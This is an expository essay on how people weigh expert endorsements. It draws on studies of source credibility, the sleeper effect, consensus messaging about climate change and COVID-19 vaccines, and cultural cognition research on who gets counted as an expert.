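# Expert authority and distrustful publics: when endorsements fail and when trusted intermediaries help

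## What an appeal to expert authority asks of a listener

Someone who appeals to expert authority asks people to accept a claim because qualified people endorse it, without giving them the evidence itself. Health agencies make such appeals about vaccines, climate scientists about warming, and now some AI researchers about the systems they build. Some of their listeners are distrustful, meaning they report low trust in the particular speaker or institution, though they may trust many other people. The common advice is that expert endorsements fail with these listeners and that someone they already trust should deliver the message instead. The best evidence on this advice is conflicting.

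Suppose a furniture restorer strips old paint with a cheap solvent, and in one month three people tell him that it is dangerous to breathe. One is a chemist at a trade fair who works for a company that sells a competing product. Another is a professor of toxicology on the local news. The third is his pastor, who has no training in chemistry and heard it from a doctor in the congregation. The restorer cannot test the claim, because he would need exposure data and years of training to interpret them. He has to judge it by what he knows about the three speakers.

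Everybody has to rely on what others know about nearly everything. Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, estimated for a class on critical reasoning that reading all of Wikipedia would take about 287,000 hours, or a little under 33 years without sleep. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

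In Hardwig's account of an appeal to authority, a listener, B, has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe some claim. B's reasons are evidence that A has done the necessary inquiry, but they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. B may be unable to do the inquiry, judge its quality, or even follow it. Hardwig still counts B's belief as rational, since otherwise people would become less rational the more their society knew. He also argues that a layman cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone he acknowledges as an expert, and that reading up and deciding for oneself usually produces worse beliefs. The philosopher Zagzebski sees less of a sacrifice in deferring, because she thinks believing on authority follows from governing one's own mind conscientiously.

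Hardwig's argument relies on a listener who "acknowledges" the expert as an expert, and nearly all the difficulty with distrustful audiences is in meeting that condition. He treats identifying the real experts as a separate, practical problem, and concedes that a layman who asks good questions will catch only the more obvious quacks. The furniture restorer is stuck on that problem.

### Competence, honesty and goodwill

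In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle described what the restorer has to decide. He wrote that speakers mislead their hearers for one of three reasons. They lack good sense and form a false opinion, they lack good character and do not say what they think, or they are sensible and upright but not well disposed to their hearers, and so may fail to recommend what they know to be best. From here on, *competence* is how likely a speaker is to judge the matter correctly. *Honesty* is how likely a speaker is to report that judgement, whatever their interests or loyalties. *Goodwill* is how much listeners think a speaker cares about people like them.

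A speaker can have any of these without the others. The chemist may know more about the solvent than anyone else in the county, but her employer gains if the restorer switches, so her competence is little evidence that she is telling him all she knows. The professor has nothing to sell, but he may never have thought about what a new solvent costs a one-man workshop, and advice that ignores the cost can be true and still be bad for this listener. The pastor wishes the restorer well and is honest with him, but on a question of chemistry he is only about as reliable as the doctor he got the claim from.

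Researchers on trust use much the same division, under the names ability, integrity and benevolence. In *'Follow the Science'*, Seyd, Hamm and colleagues review earlier studies and report that people generally rate scientists' competence above their integrity or benevolence. A communicator who answers distrust by listing more credentials is therefore emphasizing a quality that most listeners already grant. Credentials still matter, because Seyd and colleagues' own surveys of about 1,500 people each in Britain and the United States, during the coronavirus pandemic, found that competence was a central basis for trust in scientists, alongside factors such as how scientists relate to the wider population.

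### The first experiments on source credibility

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested whether it matters who is speaking when the words stay the same. History students at Yale each read a booklet of four short articles on questions then in the news, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. The researchers kept the text constant and varied the name printed at the end. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated opinion survey, 93.7% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

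The main analysis covers 244 article readings by the 61 students who attended all three sessions. The net share of readings that shifted a student's opinion towards the article, after subtracting shifts away from it, was 23.0% when the source was credible and 6.6% when it was not. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, with 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz answers correct. Hovland and Weiss describe the attitude of a *Pravda* reader as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it."

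The results varied widely by topic. On submarines, the score was 36.0% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*, while on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Each figure rests on about thirty readings, so neither comparison deserves much weight. Two features of the design matter more for distrustful audiences. First, no group read the articles without a source, so Hovland and Weiss could not tell, as they acknowledged, whether Oppenheimer's name had helped or *Pravda*'s had hurt. Second, they did not distinguish between the qualities that Aristotle separated. A Soviet newspaper and a popular picture magazine are both poor authorities, but readers would doubt the newspaper mostly for its honesty and the magazine, which was compared with a medical journal, mostly for its competence.

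Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the credible sources had dropped by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the others had risen by 7.4, which left net shifts of about 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss reasoned that readers forget an article's content at the same rate whoever wrote it, but also stop connecting the content with its author, so the author's name no longer prompts them to reject it. Psychologists call the delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted source the sleeper effect. For a time some doubted that it existed, and a 1973 review advised researchers to give up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) pooled the available studies in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found that persuasion did grow over time, but only when the arguments and the reason for doubt both made a strong first impression. The growth was larger when the reason for doubt came after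 the message, as it did in Hovland and Weiss's study, where the sources were printed at the end.

The fading also depends on nobody mentioning the source again. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953, and *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), a later meta-analysis, reports their results as effect sizes (d). These measure the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Immediately after the message, the credible source had an advantage of 0.35 over the non-credible one. Three weeks later, the advantage was 0.02 among people left alone and 0.75 among people whom the experimenters reminded of the source. An agency that prints its logo on every leaflet is, in effect, reminding people each time. Across all 53 datasets in the meta-analysis,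 the credible source's advantage averaged 0.35 at first and 0.21 at a second measurement, on average about two weeks later.

### When the speaker matters most

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed an explanation for why the speaker sometimes matters a lot and sometimes little. People who are willing and able to weigh an argument take the central route to persuasion, changing their minds, if at all, because of the argument. Others take a peripheral route and rely on cues. In *Central and Peripheral Routes*, Petty and Cacioppo write that such people may accept a proposal because an expert made it or because they heard it over a pleasant lunch. For *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recorded case for requiring final-year students to sit a comprehensive exam. The arguments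 were either strong or weak, and students were told that the case came from either a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a high-school class. Students who thought the exam would start the next year responded to the quality of the arguments, and the source made no reliable difference. For students who thought it was ten years off, the reverse was true.

The experiment does not show that people ignore credentials whenever an issue affects their own lives. Any student can judge an argument about exams, but the furniture restorer has a strong motive to weigh the toxicology without the ability to do it, and on Petty and Cacioppo's account he needs both. The manipulation was also mild. On an 11-point scale, students rated the commission's speaker 6.8 for being qualified and the high-school speaker 5.7. Kumkale and colleagues found that the source mattered most, with an effect of 0.75,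 where listeners had no existing opinion and little knowledge of the subject. Where they already had an opinion, the effect was 0.33 for the less knowledgeable and 0.24 for the more knowledgeable, a difference too small to rely on. Many people who distrust vaccine experts have presumably made up their minds about vaccines, so changing the speaker may affect them less than the laboratory average suggests.

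### Trusting, believing and acting

The restorer might trust the professor, believe the claim about the solvent, or stop using the solvent. None of these guarantees another, though discussions of distrust often conflate them. He can trust the professor but think him wrong this once. He can believe the claim while distrusting the chemist who made it, as some of the Yale students came to agree with sources they had rated untrustworthy. He can believe the claim and keep using the solvent because he has a table to deliver on Friday and the safer product costs three times as much. He can also stop using it without trusting the professor or believing the claim, because the shop no longer stocks it.

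Surveys usually ask about trust, but they measure even that imprecisely. Seyd (2025), in *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?*, points out that a person who lacks trust in a scientist need not distrust her. In one survey of 32 countries, 56% of people trusted scientists and 15% distrusted them, so more than a quarter did neither. He also warns against inferring distrust from behaviour, since fear, worldview and partisan messages all affect whether people follow scientific advice. The gap between belief and action is clearest in vaccination. Nan (2026), in *Vaccine communication*, notes that many hesitant people do get vaccinated, late or selectively, and that cost, transport and clinic hours stop some who have no objection. A messenger can do little about clinic hours. An experiment that changes questionnaire answers has therefore not yet shown that anyone will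 get vaccinated.

### Intermediaries, celebrities and better speakers

A *trusted intermediary* is someone an audience already trusts, such as a pastor, family doctor, union official or neighbour, who passes on or vouches for what experts say. Hardwig's formula can be extended to include one, so that B has grounds for relying on C's judgement of A, who has done the inquiry. In his examples C is usually another expert, like the physician who recommends a cardiologist. A pastor can take C's role only if he has a sound way of telling which doctor to believe. Otherwise, the restorer has shifted his trust to a person he likes without gaining a better connection to the evidence. Even an intermediary the audience trusts completely can pass on an error as easily as a truth, and Hardwig insists that the chain must end with someone who has the evidence.

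The restorer may admire a celebrity endorser such as a film star, but the star does not know him, will not see him next Sunday, and has often taken a fee. The star brings attention and liking. Liking does persuade people who have little at stake. Chaiken (1980) found that such listeners were persuaded more by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one. Listeners with more at stake leaned slightly the other way.

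An intermediary differs from an expert in more than manner. Training the professor to drop his jargon helps people follow him, but it doesn't change his employer, his interests or his distance from the workshop. Seyd and colleagues distinguished clarity from concern in their survey experiment, describing scientists separately by whether they used easy language and by whether they cared about ordinary people's lives. The Yale result suggests that clarity has limited effect on trust, because readers understood the article even when it was attributed to *Pravda*. Some people are both experts and intermediaries. A family doctor is an expert to her patients and an intermediary for the vaccine researchers whose trials she has not run, and Nan reports that healthcare providers are among the most trusted sources on vaccines.

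### Four views of what happens next

Researchers and communicators hold four main views of what happens when experts address people who distrust them. The first is that people underestimate how much experts agree, so experts can sway even sceptics by stating their agreement clearly, repeatedly and in one voice. The second is that listeners discount experts who seem to belong to the opposing side. The third is that distrust is often a reasonable response to doubts about experts' competence or honesty, and that a simple numerical model of a listener can make this idea precise. The fourth is that the speaker matters less than the other three views imply, and that distrustful people will change their minds when someone gives them good arguments and evidence.

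## The case for experts speaking with one voice

Some researchers think that most people would follow the experts if they knew how much the experts agree. The best-known proponents of this view are Sander van der Linden, Stephan Lewandowsky, Edward Maibach and John Cook, who study how people respond to climate science. *The Consensus Handbook* (Cook, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming, but the public's average guess is about 67%. Only 13% of Americans know that the figure is above 90%. The handbook recommends that communicators tell people how many experts agree, and that they keep this "consensus message" simple and repeat it often.

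Politics explains part of the gap, since conservatives guess lower than liberals. But even the most liberal Americans guess well below 97%, which Cook and colleagues attribute to missing information and decades of misinformation. Journalists add to the confusion when they give a lone dissenter the same airtime as a mainstream scientist. Opponents of climate policy saw early on that perceived agreement mattered. In a 2002 memo, the strategist Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep stressing scientific uncertainty, because voters who thought the science was settled would change their views. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode et al., 2025) cites an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen in which even modest dissent, such as 80% agreement instead of 98%, reduced support for environmental policies.

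Cook and colleagues also think people are right to be swayed by such numbers, because a group of experts is usually more reliable than one. They cite Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If experts judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%. The furniture restorer might suspect one professor of a mistake or a private motive, but ninety-seven toxicologists in a hundred are less likely to share either.

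The theorem assumes that the experts are independent, which a distrustful listener may doubt. If the restorer thinks that all toxicologists rely on the same funders or repeat what their seniors tell them, hearing a claim from a hundred of them gives him little more reason to believe it than hearing it from one.

### The gateway belief model

Van der Linden and his co-authors proposed the gateway belief model to explain how a consensus message works. In this model, the message raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate makes them more confident that climate change is happening and that humans cause it. It also makes them more worried about climate change, both directly and by strengthening those beliefs. Belief and worry both increase support for action. Perceived agreement is the "gateway" because the message affects everything else through it.

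*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested the model in an online survey of 1,104 Americans. Participants answered the same questions at the start and the end, mostly on scales from 0 to 100. In between, 989 saw one of ten versions of the 97% message, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor. The other 115 read unrelated material.

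The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points more than the unrelated material did. For each extra point of perceived agreement, belief that climate change is happening rose by 0.12 points, belief in human causation by 0.15 and worry by 0.07. When the effects are multiplied along the model's chain, a 12.8-point rise in perceived agreement goes with about 1.5 points more belief that climate change is happening, 1.9 points more belief in human causation and 1.3 points more worry. The effect on support for action is about half a point out of 100.

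Only the first link in this chain rests on random assignment. The researchers randomly chose who saw the message, so they can say that it caused the rise in perceived agreement. The later links rest on correlations between changes in people's answers. People who raised their estimates of agreement more, for example, also tended to become more worried. Comparing changes removes fixed differences between people, such as schooling, but not influences that shift several answers at once. Participants who guess what the researchers hope to find may raise every answer slightly, which will make it look as if each change caused the next.

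A randomized experiment can still show whether the message affects belief, worry or support overall, if researchers compare the people who saw it with those who did not. The 2015 paper reported that comparison only for perceived agreement.

### Kahan's reanalysis and the reply

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who thinks that people judge experts by their cultural allegiances, made the missing comparisons from the published data. In *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017), he first objected to a table of answers before and after the message. The table showed belief in climate change rising by 3.9 points and support for action by 1.7, but it combined people who had seen the message with people who had not. When he separated them, belief that climate change is happening had risen by 2.5 points more in the message group, and support for action by 2.1 points more. Neither difference was statistically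 significant. Worry about climate change and belief that humans are causing it did rise significantly more in the message group, but the message explained less than 1% of the variation in either.

He also pointed out that the statistical model linked the message directly only to perceived agreement, so the later correlations could have appeared even if the message had no effect on belief or support. Republicans had raised their estimates of agreement more than Democrats had, but they had not shifted significantly more on belief, worry or support. Respondents also had to assume that climate change was happening when they answered the question on human causation, so their answers could not show whether anyone who denied climate change had changed their mind.

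Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that a message can work through a chain of beliefs even when its overall effect on the last one is too small to detect. When they added direct links from the message to the other variables, those links became non-significant after accounting for perceived agreement. They attributed the weak results for belief and support largely to the small control group. They also found signs of an effect on support in the original data, where 40% of the message group changed by more than the median amount, compared with 21% of the control group. They then reported a replication with 6,301 Americans, split evenly between message and control groups.

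| Measure | Change with message | Change without | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement (0–100%) | +16.81 | +0.62 | 0.88 |
| Belief that warming is happening (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.14 |
| Belief that humans cause it (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.23 |
| Worry (1–7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.11 |
| Support for action (1–7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

The replication is evidence against Kahan's claim that the message had no effect beyond perceived agreement. He had objected that inflating a sample confuses statistical significance with importance, but a larger sample only measures an effect more precisely. Researchers need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. The original experiment had 115 people in its control group, so it could neither establish nor rule out an effect of that size.

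Kahan's point about practical importance still holds. The message increased support by 0.08 points on a seven-point scale, or about 1.3 points out of 100. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that small effects can add up and that this one followed a single brief statement. Their reply is reasonable, but it assumes that repeating the message would increase the effect, which a study with a single exposure cannot test.

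Kahan was also right about the table and about the later links. The reply rejects the word "correlational" because the model uses changes within an experiment, but nobody randomized the changes in perceived agreement. The disappearance of the direct links fits the gateway model but doesn't rule out other explanations. Logemann and colleagues, who include van der Linden, later tested the chain in reverse with a misleading petition against climate science. In their larger experiment, the petition reduced perceived agreement, belief, worry and support. The model predicts that people whose estimates of agreement fell further would also lose more belief and worry, but they did not reliably do so.

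### Tests by other researchers

Tests by other teams usually reproduce the first link and disagree about the rest. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (Kerr and Wilson, 2018) found that consensus messages increased personal agreement with scientists on climate change and on the safety of genetically modified food. *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information* (Rode, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) tested 1,048 Americans in four groups. One group read a news story about climate change and beer prices, another read the same story with two sentences on the consensus, a third read only the 97% statement, and a control group read nothing until they had answered the questions. Average estimates of agreement among scientists were 81% in the control group, 85% with the consensus article and 86% with the statement alone. Belief in climate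 change, its expected personal impact and support for action did not differ significantly. But with about 260 people per group, the experiment was too small to detect effects as small as those in the replication, and its participants already believed that most scientists agreed.

In Germany, where more people already accept that humans cause climate change, two studies described by Logemann and colleagues also changed how much agreement people perceived among scientists, but not their other attitudes. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (Rode, Remshard and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants and found increases at every step of the model, including support for action. This is good evidence of a positive average effect, though nearly half of the participants come from the replication by the model's creators.

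The effects may also fade. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which a consensus message strengthened belief in human-caused climate change without increasing support for climate policies. Six months later, the gain in belief was no longer significant.

### Czech doctors and the COVID-19 vaccines

The best evidence for the view comes from an experiment that followed what people did for more than eight months. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) first surveyed Czech doctors. The Czech Medical Chamber, which every Czech doctor has to join, circulated the survey in February 2021, and 9,650 doctors replied. Of these, 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% either wanted to get vaccinated or already had been. Only a quarter of the doctors contacted took part, so supporters of vaccination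 might have been overrepresented, but the vaccination rate among all Czech doctors later reached 88%.

The public thought doctors were divided over the vaccines. In a broadly representative sample of 2,101 adults, people guessed on average that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines and 57% wanted to be vaccinated. The most common guess for both was 50%, and about nine in ten people guessed too low.

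On 15 March 2021, when few Czechs could yet get a vaccine, the researchers showed a random half of the sample three charts with the shares of doctors who trusted the vaccines, wanted one themselves and would recommend them to patients. They also told this half, in a short text, that doctors of different ages, genders and regions held similar views. The other half received no information about the survey.

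Two weeks later, people who had seen the charts estimated doctors' support to be 5 or 6 percentage points higher than the control group did. A difference in vaccination appeared gradually as more age groups became eligible. By July, when every adult could get a vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about 4 points more likely to have had at least one dose, and the gap remained at the end of November. The estimate is 3.5 or 4.4 points depending on the statistical adjustments, with a margin of roughly 3 points either way. Because 70–75% of the control group got vaccinated, the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by 13–16%.

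Participants reported their own vaccination status, so some might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Bartoš and colleagues checked the answers against a survey by another company and against official vaccination certificates, and found no sign that the charts had led people to misreport. The effect was mainly among people who had underestimated doctors' support, as the view predicts, though the researchers call this comparison tentative.

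It is less clear that the charts worked as the gateway model describes. In the climate data, a 5-point rise in perceived agreement would correspond to only about 0.2 points more support for action. Vaccination decisions may be easier to change, since a small shift in belief is enough for someone who is almost persuaded. The charts also showed that doctors wanted the vaccine themselves. That is evidence of honesty as well as agreement, because a doctor who doubted the vaccine would have a personal reason to avoid it.

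Other vaccine studies have mixed results. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015) found that telling people about medical consensus improved their attitudes to vaccination and weakened their belief in a link with autism, but the American sample was small and unrepresentative. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, based on studies from December 2021, reports that people who perceived more scientific agreement supported vaccination more, but finds no evidence that the perception caused the support. By then, people had heard a year of arguments about the vaccines, whereas most of the Czech participants saw the charts before they could get vaccinated.

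### What the view predicts for distrustful audiences

If people resist experts mainly because they underestimate how much experts agree, correcting that mistake should have the most effect on those who underestimate it most. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, report that in a large replication conservatives and people who doubted climate change were more likely to move towards the consensus. This gives the view some support, but people with low estimates have more room to raise them, and conservatives don't necessarily distrust scientists. A proper test must measure participants' trust in the experts before they see the message.

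A test of this view also has to measure more than perceived agreement. A distrustful person can accept that 97% of climate scientists agree and conclude that 97% of them are wrong or dishonest. Rode and colleagues suggest that some conservatives acknowledge the consensus but remain unconvinced. If the view holds for distrustful people, raising their estimates of expert agreement should strengthen their own beliefs about as much as it does for everyone else, and the message should not backfire by pushing them away from the claim. A later test in 27 countries provides evidence on both predictions.

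Some supporters of this view expect trust to matter. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that how much people use consensus as a cue may depend on how much they trust scientists, and they recommend spreading the message through a variety of trusted messengers. Bartoš and colleagues expect larger effects in countries where people trust doctors more. Their experiment took place in the Czech Republic, where trust in doctors is close to the median of 29 countries, so it shows how doctors' agreement can affect people with ordinary levels of trust.

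## The case that people ask whose side an expert is on

Kahan doubts the value of consensus messages because he thinks people already know roughly where scientists stand. In *Against "consensus messaging"*, his opening statement in a debate with Lewandowsky, he reports that about 75% of both liberals and conservatives in the US could name carbon dioxide as the gas that most scientists believe raises temperatures, though only 25% of conservatives said they believed in human-caused climate change. These figures suggest that many people who reject human-caused climate change know they disagree with most scientists. They don't contradict the low guesses that Cook and colleagues reported, because people can know what most scientists think and still underestimate how many of them think it.

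Kahan's explanation is that some factual claims have acquired a social meaning. Americans who say that humans are warming the planet, or that concealed handguns deter crime, also tell others which group they belong to. When a scientist makes such a claim, listeners notice whose side the scientist seems to be on and, in Kahan's view, use that to decide whether the scientist is an expert.

### Cultural cognition

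Kahan and his colleagues use the term *cultural cognition* for people's tendency to form beliefs about risks that fit their group's values. They measure values on two scales adapted from the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. The first runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. People at the hierarchical end think that authority and resources should follow established social roles, and tend to agree that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights. Egalitarians want fewer distinctions of rank and a more equal distribution of wealth. The second scale runs from individualism to communitarianism. Individualists want people to look after themselves without government interference, while communitarians think society should secure everyone's basic needs.

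Most of this research compares hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians, who in the United States correspond loosely to right and left. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, points out that people's opinions on whether humans are heating the earth are correlated with their opinions on whether handguns increase crime, even though the evidence on the two questions is unrelated. He thinks shared values explain the correlation.

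He also thinks that forming beliefs this way can be rational. One person's opinion about global warming has no noticeable effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends over the wrong opinion. If this is right, loyalty should matter less when a false belief would directly harm the person who holds it. Kahan's favourite example is American farmers, who are among the most sceptical people in the country about climate change. Many of them still use climate forecasts, plan to buy more crop insurance and have adopted practices such as no-till farming to cope with a changing climate. The furniture restorer is similar, since a false belief about the solvent could damage his lungs. Vaccines are a harder case for the theory, because refusing one can both show loyalty and endanger the person who refuses.

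### The experiment on who counts as an expert

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman kept an author constant and changed his conclusion, the reverse of Hovland and Weiss's experiment, which had attributed the same article to different authors. Kahan and his colleagues asked about 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend was undecided about a disputed risk and planned to read a book on it. Participants saw the author's photograph and credentials, read an excerpt, and said how strongly they agreed that he was an expert.

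The three topics were global warming, deep underground disposal of nuclear waste, and laws that let citizens carry concealed handguns. The fictional author on global warming, Robert Linden, was a professor of meteorology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had a doctorate from Harvard and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Half the participants read an excerpt in which he called global warming an established danger, and the other half read one in which he said the evidence was unsettled.

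When Linden described warming as an established danger, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to consider him an expert. When he said the evidence was unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely than hierarchical individualists to consider him one. The gaps were about as large for handguns and much smaller for nuclear waste. Because both groups discounted the author who disagreed with them, Kahan, in a statement carried by UPI (2010), rejected the idea that one side believes science and the other distrusts it. Surveys about scientists in general could therefore miss the distrust Kahan describes, which people direct at whichever scientists seem to oppose them.

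The researchers also found that people with opposing values had opposing impressions of what most scientists think about these issues. Kahan attributes this to the same habit. If listeners recognize as experts mainly those who agree with them, they will get a skewed picture of expert opinion.

Selective recognition alone would not skew the count by much, however. Suppose a listener hears from 100 climate scientists, 97 of whom accept that humans are causing warming, and recognizes all three dissenters as experts but only a quarter of the others. By that listener's count, 24 of 27 experts accept it, or 89%. But if the listener sees four scientists from each side on television and applies the same standard, only one of the five recognized experts accepts it. So Kahan's account can explain why people see scientists as evenly divided only if people also hear from a selection of scientists that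 overrepresents dissenters, as they would with the equal airtime that Cook and colleagues complain about.

### Credentials and shared values

Linden's credentials were about as good as a scientist's can be, but both groups still dismissed him. If people look at the conclusion first and then decide whether its author is an expert, another degree or prize will do little to persuade them. Kahan thinks repeating the "97%" figure can even do harm, because people who have made scepticism part of their identity take it to mean they are idiots.

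Two other approaches follow from Kahan's view. One is to choose speakers who share the audience's values, since they show by example that someone can accept the claim and still belong to the group. The other is to keep decisions about what to do separate from the question of whose side people are on, as Kahan credits local leaders in Southeast Florida with doing. Residents there are as divided over climate change as other Americans, but four counties agreed on a plan with about 100 measures to deal with it. This is a single case with no comparison group, and the agreement may also reflect the threat that rising seas pose to the homes of Floridians of every political persuasion.

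The advice about speakers goes beyond what the 2011 experiment tested. The researchers varied the author's conclusion and left participants to infer his values from it, so they did not test whether people will accept an unwelcome conclusion from a scientist who shares their values. Several trials of matched speakers have since tested that directly. In a related experiment, Hicks and Lobato repeated an earlier online study in which a scientist reported whether a chemical causes harm and, in some versions, disclosed personal values. They found no evidence that people trusted a scientist more for sharing their values. They found some evidence that people trusted scientists more if they said they valued public health, and that the conclusion about the chemical affected trust. Concern for public health may reassure most listeners of a scientist's goodwill, whatever else those listeners value.

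### Different starting beliefs

Many psychologists think the 2011 result has a simpler explanation, which is that people doubt experts who contradict what they already believe. A restorer who has breathed a solvent for twenty years without feeling ill has some reason to doubt a toxicologist who calls it deadly, even if he feels no group loyalty. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians had different beliefs about global warming before they saw Linden's name, so each group could have rated him lower because they thought he was wrong.

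Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this problem affects a whole family of experiments. Researchers describe the same methods as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, or the same information as coming from a friendly or an unfriendly source, and attribute the difference in people's reactions to political motives. But changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits what people already believe, and random assignment cannot separate the effect of political motives from that of prior beliefs.

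Kahan accepts that prior beliefs can produce misleading results, and uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, to show how. A person starts with odds on a claim and multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In his example, two people read a study on climate change and both give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne starts with odds of 0.5 to 1 that humans are causing warming and ends with 1.5 to 1, so she now thinks it more likely than not. Rita starts with odds of 0.01 to 1, ends with 0.03 to 1, and still firmly disbelieves it. A poll that recorded only whether they accepted the claim would show them moving apart, even though they gave the evidence the same weight.

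Kahan distinguishes two ways people can depart from this ideal. In confirmation bias, they give evidence less weight because it conflicts with what they already believe. In *politically motivated reasoning*, they give it less weight because accepting it would put them at odds with their group. The two usually look the same from outside, since group loyalty also shaped most people's earlier beliefs. He thinks researchers can tell them apart by changing what a claim means for the group while keeping the evidence the same.

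He and his colleagues tried this by telling some people about geoengineering, technologies that might limit warming without restricting industry. People who favoured free markets then rated the evidence of global warming as considerably stronger than similar people who had not read about geoengineering did. People suspicious of markets rated it as weaker than those who had read about the need for stricter emission limits did. In other experiments, people with no previous opinion on the risks of nanotechnology still divided along the lines of their values after reading about them.

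These are better tests than the 2011 experiment, though ordinary reasoning could also explain their results. A sceptic may suspect that climate scientists exaggerate because they want more regulation. Learning that some of them are working on a different remedy gives him a reason to suspect them less. People who know nothing about nanotechnology can still reasonably guess at its risks from their opinions about industry and new technology in general.

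### Attempts to isolate the motive

Economists have since designed experiments in which a truth-seeking person would have no reason to favour either side. For *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Michael Thaler asked people politically loaded factual questions and had them give answers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might be unreliable then told them that the true figure was higher, or that it was lower. Both messages were equally plausible by their own estimates, yet people trusted the message more when it suited their politics, and their views on the questions moved further apart. Thaler also found that real information limits this distortion, which may be why people do not simply believe whatever they like.

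Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used more realistic material and found no such bias among people who were only evaluating a policy. They showed Americans real ballot propositions, told them whether supporters came from their own party or the other one, and gave them a reason for or against. Some people saw the endorsements first and others saw the reasons first. The order should not matter to someone who only wants the truth, but a partisan who already knows his party's position might dismiss reasons that conflict with it, so an endorsement should have more influence when it comes first. The order made no difference, although endorsements from a person's own party affected voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did.

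In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for it. When people knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning is less common than many researchers believe and arises mainly when people are arguing.

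Defenders of Kahan's view could reply that the test was too easy. He expects motivated reasoning on questions that have become markers of identity, and Little and Nunnari deliberately chose propositions with supporters and opponents in both parties. The political scientists Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu avoided this problem by asking people which issues they cared about and having a language model write counterarguments on those issues. According to *The Fairest Test*, mild counterarguments made people less certain of their views. Even on issues people cared deeply about, only vitriolic counterarguments produced the backfire that theories of motivated reasoning predict, pushing people further the other way.

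Kahan also relies on the finding that the most knowledgeable liberals and conservatives disagree the most about climate change, which he would not expect if ignorance were the problem. *Bayesian or biased?*, an experiment by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, compared people's revised political beliefs with what Bayes' theorem required. More analytic thinkers came closer to the correct answer and showed little sign of using their ability to protect their side. Reasoning well is different from knowing a lot about climate science, but the result makes it less likely that the best reasoners are generally the most biased.

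*Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) provides the evidence closest to the 2011 experiment. The researchers asked Americans what they would believe about climate change if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing it. At each level, participants also rated the scientists' skill at finding the truth and their bias, meaning a tendency to take a position regardless of the evidence. Republicans saw scientists who rejected the consensus as credible and Democrats did not, much as Kahan would predict. But when the hypothetical agreement rose, people in both parties raised their belief in human-caused warming by an average of 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement, and the researchers detected no difference between the parties.

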